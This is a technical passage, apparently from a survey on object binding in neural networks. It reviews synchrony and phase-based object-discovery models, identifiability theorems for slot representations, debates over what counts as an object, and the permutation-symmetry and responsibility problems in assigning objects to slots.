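Von der Malsburg proposed avoiding the superposition catastrophe by using the timing of firing. Suppose the units for red and left fire together, and the units for blue and right fire together a moment later. Averaged over a second, all four are equally active, as in the ambiguous code (1, 1, 1, 1). The firing rates encode which features are present, and synchrony encodes which ones belong together. In a table of units against moments, each object contributes its features multiplied by its firing times, so this too is a tensor product, with patterns in time as the role vectors.

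In 1993 Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde extended binding by synchronous firing from features to variables. In their network, the unit for the role "giver" fires in step with the unit for John, and the unit for "recipient" fires in step with the unit for Mary. A link from "recipient" to "owner" makes the owner unit fire in step with Mary's unit too, so the network has inferred that Mary owns what John gave her. Each cycle has room for only a few distinct firing times, so the network can keep only a few individuals apart at a time, although each can fill many roles.

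Recent image models replace the firing times with an angle. Each unit's activity becomes an arrow, whose length shows how strongly a feature is present and whose direction indicates which object it belongs to. *Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery* (2022) describes the Complex AutoEncoder, in which the arrow is a complex number and its direction is called the phase. Like any autoencoder, the network compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction uses only the lengths, so the network is never given correct directions to learn from.

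The directions get their meaning from how the arrows combine. Suppose a unit averages three inputs of length 1, two pointing the same way and the third pointing the opposite way. Averaging the arrows gives a length of (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3, while averaging only their lengths gives 1. The model uses the mean of these two numbers, 2/3, which is what it would get if the third input had length 0. Features with opposite directions therefore don't affect each other's processing, and those in between have a partial effect. Since the parts of one object help predict one another, the network reconstructs images better if it lines up their arrows. After training, a standard clustering method groups the pixels by direction, and these groups are the model's objects.

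The first version handled only grey images with up to three simple shapes. Two dimensions leave little room for clearly different directions, so *Rotating Features for Object Discovery* (Löwe, Lippe and colleagues, 2023) gave the arrows more dimensions. On images with four shapes, the grouping score, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.69 for the Complex AutoEncoder to 0.99 with six dimensions. With ten shapes the model still scored 0.96. Because the clustering comes afterwards, the number of objects doesn't have to be fixed in advance, as it does in slot models. A model trained on images of six shapes kept a fairly constant score on images with two to ten. Slot Attention, a widely used slot model, did better when given the right number of objects and worse otherwise.

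The model's score fell from 0.98 to 0.49 when the four shapes could have any of five colours, because it tended to group different shapes of the same colour. Adding each object's depth to the input solved the problem. In *Contrastive Training of Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery*, Stanić, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2023) changed the architecture and added a second training objective, which allowed a phase-based model to separate more than three objects in colour scenes.

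Touska and Cerfontaine (2026), in *CORE*, blame the way Rotating Features turns its arrows. It adds a learned offset, which also changes their length, whereas CORE uses a pure rotation. With five colours and no depth, CORE scored 0.99, but the rotation explains only part of the improvement. CORE also removed a squashing function at the output and changed how the network enlarges its internal maps. When Touska and Cerfontaine made the same two changes to Rotating Features, its score on another set of simple coloured shapes rose from 0.13 to 0.92, against 0.98 for CORE.

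A second line of work reduces the dependence on clustering. An object's direction is ordinarily arbitrary, so later layers can't read the object from a fixed place. *OrthoRF* (Touska, Fagginger Auer and colleagues, 2026) trains Rotating Features with a penalty that pushes the internal representations for different dimensions towards right angles, and with competition between the dimensions at every layer. Each object then ends up on its own axis, and a simple threshold recovers it. Where one shape covers another, an intermediate layer also contains the hidden part, with 98% overlap with the full shapes, compared with about 80% for Rotating Features. Part of that gap comes from the evaluation, because the clustering assigns each pixel to only one object.

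OrthoRF gives each object its own axis, so it effectively returns to slots and has only as many independent roles as dimensions. With three dimensions and four shapes, it scored 0.65, while the ordinary Rotating Features scored 0.94. Directions that don't have to be at right angles can separate more objects than there are dimensions, but the read-out is less certain. Touska and colleagues tested OrthoRF on simple shapes, handwritten digits paired with shapes, and simulated microscope images of computer chips, but not on photographs.

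### Oscillators and photographs

The models so far compute their directions in a single pass through the network. *Recurrent Complex-Weighted Autoencoders for Unsupervised Object Discovery* (2024) instead starts with random phases, which stand for having no idea yet what belongs together, and refines them over repeated passes. Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, took the refinement rule from physics. In the Kuramoto model, every oscillator i has a phase θᵢ that changes at the rate

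ωᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ),

where ωᵢ is its natural speed and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection to oscillator j. A positive connection pulls the two phases together and a negative one pushes them to opposite sides.

The resulting model, AKOrN, replaces single phases with unit vectors in several dimensions and learns the connections from data. Its most successful form uses attention to compute the connections, so they depend on the image. *Kuramoto Attention* (2026) proves that, in a suitably designed attention layer, each update is a Kuramoto step that pulls a token's phases towards those of the tokens it attends to.

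Keeping the oscillators for different objects out of step is harder than synchronising those for the same object. *From Cortical Synchronous Rhythm to Brain Inspired Learning Mechanism* (2026) reports a toy test in which a network had to separate simple shapes. Without the network's special coupling and time lag, all the oscillators fell into one common phase, so the network represented everything as a single object.

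Photographs are the hardest test. A common score is the average overlap between each object's true outline and the model's best-fitting group, where overlap is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. The table shows this score on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with hand-drawn outlines. In the "class" column, all objects of one kind, such as all the people in a picture, count as one object. Several models start from the features of DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, instead of pixels.

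| Method | Each object (%) | Each class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Image cut into regular rectangles | 24.7 | 25.9 |
| Rotating Features, from pixels | 28.2 | 32.0 |
| Clustering of DINO features | 36.3 | 40.5 |
| Complex AutoEncoder, from DINO features | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| Rotating Features, from DINO features | 40.7 | 46.0 |
| CORE, from DINO features | 40.8 | 46.2 |
| SPOT (slots), from DINO features | 48.3 | 55.6 |
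| Slot Diffusion (slots), from DINO features | 50.4 | 55.3 |
| AKOrN, trained on photographs | 52.0 | 60.3 |

Rotating Features barely beats a grid of rectangles when it is trained from pixels alone. When it starts from DINO features, it scores about four points higher than simple clustering of the same features, so most of the grouping was already in the DINO features. CORE's advantage on coloured shapes does not carry over.

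AKOrN was the first synchrony model to match slot models on photographs without using another network's features. Miyato and colleagues trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to produce similar outputs for altered copies of a picture, and then grouped its output features without further training. On COCO, a set of everyday scenes, it scored 31.3% for objects and 40.3% for classes, behind SPOT's 35.0% and 44.7%. Ordinary self-supervised transformers scored up to 47.3% for objects on Pascal VOC and 29.4% on COCO, so synchronisation seems to add between two and five points. On computer-generated scenes with elaborate textures, AKOrN scored 88.5 out of 100 for grouping, against 92.9 for the best slot model. When the objects had the same texture as the background, AKOrN scored 77.0 and the slot model 86.2.

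A score of 52% means that the overlap between the best-matching group and the real object typically covers only about half of their combined area. This is not yet accurate enough for a robot that has to grip one block without disturbing its neighbour. These models also output a grouping of pixels, which is less than a stored variable. In Rotating Features, the objects are well separated in the final output, but Löwe and colleagues could extract at most two at a time from the compressed middle layer, where a reasoning system would ideally read them. AKOrN's arrows always have length 1, so a single oscillator can't represent the absence of a feature, and Miyato and colleagues expect the model to do poorly on tasks that require remembering what was there.

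Role codes need object vectors as input. A tensor product, for example, can store "A is the red block" exactly and return it on request, but only if another part of the network has already computed, from the pixels, a vector for the red block without any of the blue block's features. Synchrony models start from pixels or features and group them into objects, but each object's phase is arbitrary, so another mechanism has to connect that phase to the name A.

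Training a synchrony model to reconstruct images also does not ensure that its groups correspond to objects, because a model can reproduce two red shapes accurately whether it groups them as one object or two. On the five-colour shapes, Rotating Features had about a tenth of CORE's reconstruction error but grouped the shapes far worse.

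## Why an image does not settle what counts as an object

Any network that learns only by reconstructing images can fail in the way Rotating Features did on coloured shapes.

1. Many divisions of an image into parts explain its pixels equally well.
2. Training a network only to reconstruct images rewards all of these divisions alike.
3. What the network's entity variables end up standing for therefore depends on something else: assumptions built into the network, further data, or the task.

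Suppose images of a table differ only in how far a red block and a blue block are from its left edge. One network stores the red block's distance in slot 1 and the blue block's in slot 2. Another stores the sum of the two distances in slot 1 and the red distance minus the blue distance in slot 2. If the red block is at 3 and the blue block is at 7, the second network's slots hold 10 and −4. Its decoder, the part that turns slots back into an image, recovers the positions as (10 + (−4))/2 = 3 and (10 − (−4))/2 = 7. Both networks reproduce the image exactly, but in the second, moving the red block changes both slots, so neither slot can be bound to a symbol that stands for a single block.

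An image also does not fix the scale at which to divide it into objects. Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026), in *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, point out that a chair can be one object, or a back, a seat and legs, or many small surfaces, and that training a model to reconstruct its input does not favor any of these. In their experiments, the scale depended on the designer's choices. They trained DINOSAUR, a slot model that reconstructs DINOv2's features instead of pixels, once with 7 slots and once with 35. Which model scored better depended on the outlines used for evaluation. On COCO, using 35 slots lowered the average overlap with hand-drawn object outlines from 28.0% to 22.9%. On PACO, a set of photographs with outlines of both objects and parts, it raised the overlap from 18.2% to 23.1%.

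Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues also built a model that divides an image into objects and then each object into parts. Its part slots matched only 2.2% of the parts that people had outlined in PACO. Yet a language model given those slots answered 48.6% of questions about images correctly, compared with 47.5% when given DINOSAUR's seven slots. The model's division was usable, though it mostly differed from the one people had drawn.

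### Hard cases

A single photograph of what looks like two stacked blocks could show two loose blocks or one two-coloured tower, and a network can reconstruct it perfectly from either description. The difference shows only in other images, where the blocks either do or don't appear apart. Similarly, if every training image showed a hand holding a cup in the same grip, a network could store hand and cup as one object without losing accuracy. People also have evidence from touch. Greff and colleagues give the example of writing with a pen, where the sensations of fingers touching each other, the pen and the paper are easy to tell apart, and the feel and the sight of the pen point to a common cause.

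A tree and its leaves are easier to handle, because the leaves are part of the tree and a system could keep both levels. Other divisions cut across each other. Greff and colleagues mention a page of text, which a reader can divide into lines or into sentences. A sentence may start partway through one line and end partway through another, so neither division is a finer version of the other.

In an ambiguous figure, even the number of objects is uncertain. The same marks can be read as the letter B or the number 13, so they form either one character or two. People can see the 1 and the 3 together, but they can't see the 13 and the B at once. Greff and colleagues conclude that the process that forms objects should have several stable outcomes and settle on one at a time. A network that always gives the same answer for an image can't do this.

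Reconstruction handles a hole worse than the other cases. The pixels inside a hole in a table show the floor, so a network can reconstruct them without creating a variable for the hole. A robot would still need that variable to put a peg in the hole.

These cases support the first premise if "equally well" refers to accuracy, but less so if economy counts too. Greff and colleagues describe three balloons in front of a forest. A viewer can guess the hidden part of a balloon from the part still showing, but can't infer a fully hidden balloon from the forest. They propose placing the boundaries of objects at these "borders of predictability", so that each object is easy to predict from its own parts and hard to predict from its surroundings. A division that joined half a balloon to some trees would be accurate but wasteful, since the network would have to describe the balloon's colour and position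 twice.

This excludes many divisions but doesn't single one out. Larger objects are more independent of their surroundings, and smaller ones are easier to reuse, so Greff and colleagues expect a range of good compromises. Limited storage therefore favors some divisions over others, which weakens the second premise for realistic networks. How much it narrows the choice is a mathematical question.

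### When a network must find the right objects

Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues proved the first theorem on the subject in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (2023). They assume that each image comes from K true slots, z₁ to z_K, which all hold the same number of values, such as one block's position, size and colour. A smooth function f turns these values into pixels, as a graphics program would. The function is also reversible, so different values always give different images.

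A network achieves **slot identifiability** if each true slot corresponds to exactly one of the network's slots and a smooth, reversible function relates the two. The network may store a block's width in different units, or mix width with height, but it must not mix the properties of different blocks. The theorem doesn't determine which slot represents which object.

The theorem requires two assumptions about f. The first is **compositionality**, which here means that no pixel depends on more than one slot. This is narrower than the composition of structures from entities and relations. Let Iₖ be the set of pixels that change when slot k changes slightly. Compositionality requires that Iₖ and Iⱼ share no pixels when k and j differ. The sets can change from scene to scene because objects move.

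The second is **irreducibility**, which means that no part of an object is independent of the rest. To define it, Brady and colleagues count the independent ways in which a set of pixels can change as the slot's numbers change. The mathematical name for this count is the rank of the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each pixel responds to each number. A slot is irreducible if, however one divides its pixels into two sets S₁ and S₂,

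rank(S₁ and S₂ together) < rank(S₁) + rank(S₂).

Suppose a slot holds the position and brightness of one block. Each half of the block can change in two ways, by moving and by brightening. The whole block can also change in only two ways, which is less than 2 + 2, so the halves belong together. If the slot held two loose blocks, each could change in two ways and the pair in four. Since 4 equals 2 + 2, the slot would be reducible, and the definition would count two objects. If the blocks were glued into a tower, they would share a position but keep separate brightnesses. Each block could still change in two ways, but the tower could change in only three, which is less than four, so the definition would count one object. Most people would also count the loose blocks as two objects and the tower as one.

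By the theorem, if f meets both assumptions, any reversible network whose decoder is also compositional achieves slot identifiability. Without compositionality in the decoder, a network could store sums and differences, as in the example of the two distances. Without irreducibility in the world, it could group objects differently from the true slots. For example, if one true slot held objects P and Q and another held R and S, a network could put P with R and Q with S. Every pixel would still depend on only one slot, and every reconstruction would be perfect.

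The proof combines the two by counting storage. Suppose there are two blocks with two numbers each, and the network has two slots that hold two numbers each. If slot 1 were responsible for the left halves of both blocks, it would need both numbers for each block, four in total, but it has room for only two. Some of the information would have to go into slot 2, so some pixel would depend on both slots, which compositionality forbids.

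This argument fails if slots can hold more information than an object's description requires, as they can in practical slot models. Brady and colleagues tested three such models on images of two to four simple shapes. Each slot held 16 numbers, although five properties fully described each object. Models with lower reconstruction error and fewer pixels that depended on several slots generally recovered the objects better, as the theorem predicts. But the slots also contained information about other objects, which the decoder apparently did not use. A network that reads the slots directly, such as a robot's controller, might use it.

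Brady and colleagues also turned compositionality into a training penalty. For every pixel and every pair of slots, the penalty multiplies the pixel's sensitivity to one slot by its sensitivity to the other, then adds up the products. The total is zero only if no pixel depends on two slots. Networks with both the penalty and the reconstruction error close to zero recovered the true slots, but the data in that test were lists of 40 to 100 numbers. The penalty takes too much computation to use with large image models.

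The theorem is compatible with the argument because it requires more than reconstruction. The decoder must assign each pixel to one slot, and the process that generates the images must work the same way.

### Combinations missing from the training images

The 2023 theorem assumes that every combination of object properties can occur in the training data. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) requires only that each object appears with each of its possible properties in some image. A network could then be trained on red squares in some images and blue triangles in others, and have to handle an image containing both.

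The guarantee has two more requirements. First, the decoder must be additive, meaning that it renders each slot separately and adds up the resulting pictures. A slot's rendering then can't depend on what else is in the scene, so it stays correct in a new combination. Second, the encoder must also handle new combinations, which an additive decoder doesn't ensure. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore add a training step in which they combine slots from two different images, decode the mixture into a new image, and train the encoder to recover the combined slots from it.

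They tested this with Slot Attention on images of two shapes. Its slots predicted the true properties with a score of 0.99 out of 1 on familiar combinations, but only 0.81 on unfamiliar ones. An additive decoder alone raised the score on unfamiliar combinations to 0.83. Adding the encoder training raised it to 0.92, and starting the slots from fixed values instead of random ones raised it to 0.94. Object slots alone therefore do not ensure generalisation to new combinations, although many researchers have expected them to.

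These images contained no overlapping objects. Slot Attention's usual decoder handles overlap by producing a mask for each slot and making the masks compete for every pixel, so a front block can replace the one behind it. This competition also stops the decoder from being additive. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) acknowledges that its theorems don't cover the masked decoders in common use. A designer who wants the guarantee for new combinations has to give up the usual way of handling occlusion.

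### Occlusion, shadow and contact

Compositionality fails at the edge of an overlap. A pixel on the border between a front block and a back block changes if the front block moves or the back block gets a new colour. Shadows and reflections violate compositionality over larger areas. For example, the brightness of the table in a block's shadow depends on both the table and the block.

Later theorems allow some interaction. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, start from the principle that parts of the same thing interact in more complex ways than parts of different things. A car's front half can't move without its back half, but the car can drive past a house without changing it. They measure complexity with derivatives. At order 0, two slots never affect the same pixel, which is the 2023 assumption. At order 1, they may affect the same pixel, but one slot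 can't change how the pixel responds to the other. For example, if one slot sets p and the other sets q, the pixel's value could be p + q. At order 2, one slot can change how the pixel responds to the other, as when the value is p × q. The theorem says that if interactions between objects stay at or below some order, and no object can be split into parts whose interactions are that simple, then a reversible network whose decoder obeys the same limit recovers the objects. They proved this up to order 2, with some further technical conditions.

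Order 2 partly covers shadows, because a shadow multiplies the brightness of the surface it falls on. But the theorem allows only products of the numbers in the slots. When a block slides along the table, the darkening at a given pixel switches on and off as the shadow passes, and is not proportional to the block's position. Strictly, then, the theorem still does not cover moving shadows or moving occluders.

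The practical method that came out of this work is less strict than the theory. It trains a transformer decoder, which uses attention to draw on the slots, with a penalty whenever a pixel attends to more than one slot. Brady and colleagues (2024) tried it on CLEVR6, a set of computer-generated scenes of up to six solids with shadows and reflections. Slot Attention with a decoder that renders each slot separately scored 97.0 out of 100 for grouping but could not reproduce the reflections. The transformer trained with the penalty reproduced them and scored 96.5.

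Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) relax the pixel condition in *Mechanistic Independence*. In one version, two objects may share pixels as long as the pixels affected by any single property of one object are never all affected by a single property of the other. Partial occlusion, shadows and reflections can all satisfy this, but an object visible only in a mirror can't. A small plain block in front of a large plain one can also break the condition, because moving the small block changes only the pixels along its edge, and all of those also depend on the large block's colour.

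| Situation | No pixel depends on two objects (2023) | Separate renderings add up | Neither set of pixels contains the other (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial occlusion | Fails at the border | Generally fails | Often holds |
| Shadow or reflection | Fails | Generally fails | Holds unless only the reflection is visible |
| Contact without overlap | Fails only at the shared edge | Holds | Holds |

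Contact looks harmless in the table because the difficulty lies in the data. The 2023 theorem allows objects to be correlated, which is sensible because a coffee cup makes a table more likely without being part of it. But it requires that every combination of properties can occur, and two solid blocks can't occupy the same place. Wiedemer and colleagues replace this requirement with convexity, which means that if two scenes can occur, so can every scene halfway between them. Solid blocks break that condition too, because if A and B can swap places, the scene halfway between the two arrangements has both blocks in the same spot. The 2024 theorem instead requires kinds of connectedness, one of which is that any two possible scenes are joined by a path of possible scenes. Blocks on a table meet this condition because one block can go round the other.

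If a hand never lets go of a cup, no theorem of this kind will show that they are separate objects. They share a position, as the glued blocks do, so they are one object under the definition.

As the theory suggests, practical models struggle with overlapping objects. *Multi-Part Object Representations via Graph Structures and Co-Part Discovery* (2025) reports tests in which DINOSAUR and another slot model blurred the borders between overlapping multi-part objects, and two other methods failed to separate the objects at all. A new model that represents the parts explicitly did much better.

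### Whether there are objects apart from tasks

Greff and colleagues argue that no definition of an object holds across all contexts. They note that philosophers, linguists and psychologists have long disagreed about the definition, and that even a river or a mirror is hard to bound precisely. They therefore define objects by their use, as building blocks that help a system predict and act, and they want the task to influence how the input is divided into objects. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) makes the related argument that testing whether each slot isolates one object is too restrictive a measure of progress.

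The opposing view is that physical cohesion determines what counts as an object, regardless of anyone's purposes. A "Spelke object", named after the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, is a thing whose parts move together. Gestalt psychologists had earlier described a similar grouping principle called common fate. By this standard two loose blocks are two objects and a glued tower is one, whatever the robot intends to do with them. Brady and colleagues (2023) connect irreducibility to this idea, since the parts of a thing that moves as a whole share information about its location. But their definition is broader than cohesion, because parts that share only a colour or texture can also count as belonging together.

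Cohesion resolves several of the hard cases. The cup is separate from the hand because the hand can put it down, and a leaf becomes an object of its own when it falls. A photograph is not enough because cohesion concerns what would happen if something moved, and a still image doesn't record that. Motion and action can supply this evidence. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues likewise suspect that still images alone are too weak a signal for learning stable parts and wholes.

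The two sides disagree mainly about what a variable should be able to stand for besides blocks. For a robot that grips things, cohesion is the better default, because a gripper that treats two loose blocks as one will drop one of them, whatever its task. But people also give instructions about holes, puddles, piles and lines of text, which don't hold together as bodies when they move. A system limited to cohesive bodies could bind A to the peg but could not bind a variable to the hole.

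## Why interchangeable variables are hard to assign

Even when it is clear what the objects are, a network still has to assign each one to a particular variable, or slot. If a table holds a red block and a blue block, the network can correctly describe it with the red block in slot 1 and the blue one in slot 2, or the other way round. With K objects and K slots there are K! = K × (K − 1) × … × 1 correct assignments, which is 2 for two blocks and 3,628,800 for ten. Exchanging the contents of two slots leaves the model's description of the scene unchanged, a property called **permutation symmetry**.

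Designers want slots to be interchangeable because using the same weights for each one lets all the slots share what the network learns and allows the number of slots to change. In *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) trained a network with seven slots on scenes of up to six objects. They then ran it with eleven slots on scenes of up to ten, and it still separated the objects well. A network with different weights for each slot would have had no weights for the four extra slots.

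The symmetry also affects training. If a labelled example lists the red block first and the network has put it in slot 2, the network has not made a mistake. The usual remedy is to compare the slots with the labels using the pairing that gives the smallest total error, which the Hungarian algorithm finds.

*OA-WAM* (2026) describes a robot manipulation model with interchangeable object slots. The slots carry no slot numbers, and the paper proves that reordering them leaves the robot's action unchanged. The proof requires each object's address, which includes a separate identity code, to move with the rest of its slot. In such a design, a name like A has to attach to the identity code, because the slot's position has no meaning.

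### Slots that start equal stay equal

Suppose all the slots start with the same vector, and the network updates them repeatedly with one deterministic rule f. Because f treats the slots alike, reordering its input reorders its output in the same way, so f(PX) = P f(X) for any reordering P of the list of slots X.

Let P exchange slots 1 and 2. If these slots are equal, exchanging them changes nothing, so PX = X. It follows that

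f(X) = f(PX) = P f(X).

Exchanging the two updated slots therefore changes nothing either, so they are equal too. The same argument applies to every later update. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Multiset-Equivariant Set Prediction with Approximate Implicit Differentiation*, give this proof for any list with repeated elements.

In the table example, two equal slots attend to the same patches in the same proportions. If the blocks are at positions 3 and 7 and the slots attend to both equally, each slot records position 5, where there is no block. *Unlocking Slot Attention by Changing Optimal Transport Costs* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2023) gives the example of a picture of two cats and a dog. A network that looks up "cat", "cat" and "dog" can locate the dog perfectly, but both cat queries return the average of the two cats' positions.

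The 2021 work tested this limitation. Each input was a list of 64 items from four classes, and the network had to number the items within each class, so that a, a, b, b, b becomes a0, a1, b0, b1, b2. Networks that treat equal items alike never got a whole list right, however much data they had. Adding random noise to the items raised accuracy to between 23% and 29%. A network given a code for each item's place in the list can also tell equal items apart, but it scored 0% when trained on the smallest dataset and needed 100 times as much data to reach 94.4%. iDSPN, which can separate equal items without relying on their order, scored 96.8% when trained on the smallest dataset.

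Slots that differ only slightly cause similar trouble. To push two slots apart so that values of 0 and 0.001 become −1 and 1.001, the network must magnify their difference about 2,000 times, and it must push in the opposite direction if the difference changes sign. Most networks can only approximate such a switch because they compute continuous functions, in which a small enough change in the input makes only a small change in the output.

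### The responsibility problem

Giving every slot a fixed role could avoid ties and would make the network an ordinary function from an image to an ordered list of objects. Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2019), in *FSPool*, showed that such a function cannot be continuous. They called this the **responsibility problem**, because at some point each output must suddenly become responsible for a different object.

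Suppose two identical discs, P and Q, sit on opposite sides of a turntable with a radius of 1. When the turntable has turned through an angle θ, P is at (cos θ, sin θ) and Q is at (−cos θ, −sin θ).

| Angle | Disc P | Disc Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 45° | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, −0.71) |
| 90° | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| 135° | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| 180° | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |

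The discs have exchanged places by the last row, and because they are identical, the image is the same as in the first row. Suppose slot 1 holds (1, 0) at the start. A function always gives the same output for the same image, so slot 1 must also hold (1, 0) at the end. But the discs are always 2 apart, so if the slot's contents changed gradually, slot 1 would follow disc P and end at (−1, 0). Slot 1 must therefore jump from one disc to the other at some angle.

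Under the rule "slot 1 takes the disc further to the right", the contents of slot 1 jump at 90°. At 89° slot 1 holds (0.02, 1.00), and at 91° it holds (0.02, −1.00). Each disc has moved about 0.03, but the position in slot 1 has changed by 2. A different rule can move the jump to another angle but can't remove it.

Hayes, Saitis and Fazekas (2023), in *The Responsibility Problem in Neural Networks with Unordered Targets*, prove that every possible rule for assigning objects to slots has such jumps when objects have two or more continuous properties. Suppose first that the rule ranks objects consistently. With a suitable choice of coordinates, every such ranking works like dictionary order, comparing first coordinates and using the second only to break ties. Put one disc at (0, 0) and another directly above it at (0, 1). The lower disc comes first, so it goes into slot 1. If the upper disc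 moves left by 0.001, it comes first instead, and the position in slot 1 jumps by about 1. The same happens wherever the pair is placed, so there are infinitely many such scenes.

If the rule has no consistent ranking, it must put some pair of objects in one order in one scene and in the reverse order in another. If the rest of the first scene gradually changes into the second while the pair stays still, the order must flip at some point.

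The result doesn't apply to discs on a line, because they can't exchange places without passing through each other, so ordering them from left to right causes no jump. It also doesn't apply when the items come from a finite list, such as a set of labels, because one label can't gradually turn into another. It does apply to blocks on a table, because one block can gradually move around the other.

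*Better Set Representations For Relational Reasoning* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2020) extended the 2019 result from sets of points to images. If a continuous process turns a set of objects into an image, any function that recovers the objects as an ordered list must be discontinuous. Interchangeability also limits the identifiability theorem of Brady and colleagues. The theorem assumes that different slot values always give different images, which is false if swapping the contents of two true slots leaves the image unchanged.

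### Whether a network can approximate the jump

A continuous function can closely approximate one that jumps, so the proof does not by itself show that networks will fail in practice. On the turntable, a network could move slot 1 from one disc to the other while the angle goes from 89° to 91°. At 90° the slot would point to the empty centre, but only about one image in ninety would be affected. Hayes and colleagues cite a result that an ordinary network's worst-case error can be arbitrarily large, but a robot might seldom encounter the inputs that cause it.

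Experiments support the objection only for small sets. In the 2019 study, networks had to compress the corners of a regular polygon into a short code and then reproduce them. Only the polygon's rotation varied. A polygon with n corners looks the same after every turn of 360/n degrees, so more corners mean more jumps per full turn, and all the outputs change at each jump. The table shows the reconstruction error in hundredths. This error is the sum of the squared distances from each point to the nearest point in the other set. The random guess is a polygon of the right size at a random rotation.

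| Corners | Ordinary network | Random guess | Network that restores the input order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.517 | 72.848 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.400 | 19.866 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 0.251 | 5.112 | 0.001 |
| 16 | 1.266 | 1.271 | 0.000 |
| 32 | 0.326 | 0.322 | 0.001 |

With up to eight corners, the ordinary network's error was at most 5% of the error from random guessing, so it approximated the jumps fairly well. With 16 or more, it was no better than guessing and produced the same points whatever the input. Larger layers and a longer code did not help at 16 corners. The network in the last column stores the order in which the points arrived and puts its output back in that order. This avoids the jump but requires a list of points as input, so the network can't start from an image.

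Huang and colleagues (2020) started from images, each containing up to ten coloured circles. They counted an image as correctly divided if the number of filled slots matched the number of circles. An ordinary network correctly divided 45.1% of images with one circle, 16.5% with two and 1.9% with five. They then added a step that adjusts the slots until, together, they encode to the same vector as the image, which lets slots change roles abruptly. The figures rose to 95.8%, 88.7% and 65.2%.

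The ordinary network also blurred the jump. When Huang and colleagues moved a circle from left to right, the network gradually transferred it from one slot to another and failed to divide the image into objects during the transfer. For a robot, this would mean two slots each holding part of a block. The network's low scores suggest that such failures were common, not confined to a narrow band of images.

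In a third test, networks had to predict the shape, material, colour and size of every object in computer-generated scenes of up to ten objects. An ordinary network with ordered slots scored 19.8%, Slot Attention 94.3% and iDSPN 98.8%. The ordered network also lacked Slot Attention's attention mechanism, which may explain part of the gap. iDSPN compresses the whole image into one vector, as ordinary networks often do, but then searches for a set of objects that would produce that vector. Its success suggests that respecting the symmetry matters even without attention. When a prediction also had to place the object within 0.125 units, on axes running from −3 to 3, iDSPN scored 76.9% and the best version of Slot Attention 7.9%.

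These networks were small by 2026 standards, and a larger one might learn sharper approximations. But the errors can still matter even if a sharp approximation exists, because training has to find it.

### Breaking the symmetry

Greff and colleagues sort slots into four kinds, based on what distinguishes one slot from another. Three of these kinds give slots different roles from the start, and each of the three restricts what a slot can represent.

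The most direct solution is to impose an order, such as left to right, but then the list changes abruptly whenever two objects swap places. Averaging the output over several orders is an alternative, but *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (2024) shows that no reasonably small collection of orders keeps the result continuous, and averaging over every order of ten objects would take 3,628,800 evaluations. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) identifies these abrupt changes as the cause of weak results in some methods that put their inputs into a standard order. A related approach gives each slot its own learned starting vector. Locatello and colleagues note that the network then cannot use more slots than it had in training, since the extra ones have no learned vector.

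**Sequential slots** are ordered by time. The network attends to one object at each step, with the same weights every time, and can take as many steps as it needs. However, later parts of the network can't access all the objects at once unless another mechanism collects them, and what the network stores at one step can depend on earlier steps. If the order in which it visits the objects depends only on the image, that order must also change abruptly at some point as the image changes smoothly.

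**Spatial slots** each belong to a location, such as one cell of a grid over the image, so it is easy to decide where information goes. The 2019 study notes that detectors with fixed candidate boxes, such as Faster R-CNN, avoid the responsibility problem for this reason. But like any code organised by location, spatial slots lose track of a block that moves. According to Greff and colleagues, they suit objects that are well separated and fit the region each slot covers.

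**Category slots** each hold one kind of thing. With one slot for red blocks and another for blue blocks, "put A on B" would keep working however the two blocks moved, because the red one would always go into the same slot. The scheme would fail if someone added a second red block, since both would belong in that slot. The turntable's identical discs would also share a slot, so they could not be separated. Greff and colleagues mention some evidence that people also hold fewer items in working memory when the items share features, but people can still see that two identical discs are separate objects.

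A network can also use its memory of the previous moment. Suppose a person names the right-hand disc A and then rotates the turntable 180 degrees. A is now on the left, although the image is the same as before. No function of the current image alone can identify A correctly both times, even if it is allowed to jump. If slot 1 carries its contents from frame to frame, it can follow disc A the whole way round without a jump. The network still has to assign the discs in the first image without any history, and an error made there carries forward.

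**Instance slots** are the most general kind. They have no order, place or category, and any slot can hold any object, so the network has to take the others into account when filling one. Locatello and colleagues draw each slot's starting vector at random from one shared distribution, then refine all the slots together over a few rounds. The starting vectors differ, so the proof about equal slots doesn't apply, but no slot has a permanent role. The method also works for any number of slots, because the network can draw more starting vectors.

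The responsibility problem remains even with random starts. For any one draw, the network is still a function from an image to an ordered list, so its output must jump or contain errors somewhere, though the location of the jump varies from draw to draw. The slot numbers also become meaningless. The red block may be in slot 1 on one run and slot 4 on the next, so the robot has to find A by the slot's contents each time.

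Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain that too little randomness makes it hard for the network to separate the slots, while too much can make the results unreliable. Slots that start out different can also become alike later. In an earlier experiment they describe, with two objects and five slots, the three unused slots became nearly identical. If several new objects then enter the scene, all three slots will at best bind to the same new object.

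A method called MESH separates slots that are alike by adjusting the table of scores that determines which patch goes to which slot. It adds a tiny amount of noise to the scores, then changes them in a few steps so that each patch is assigned more fully to a single slot. These steps amplify the noise where slots are alike, which makes the slots differ. All the slots can therefore start from the same vector.

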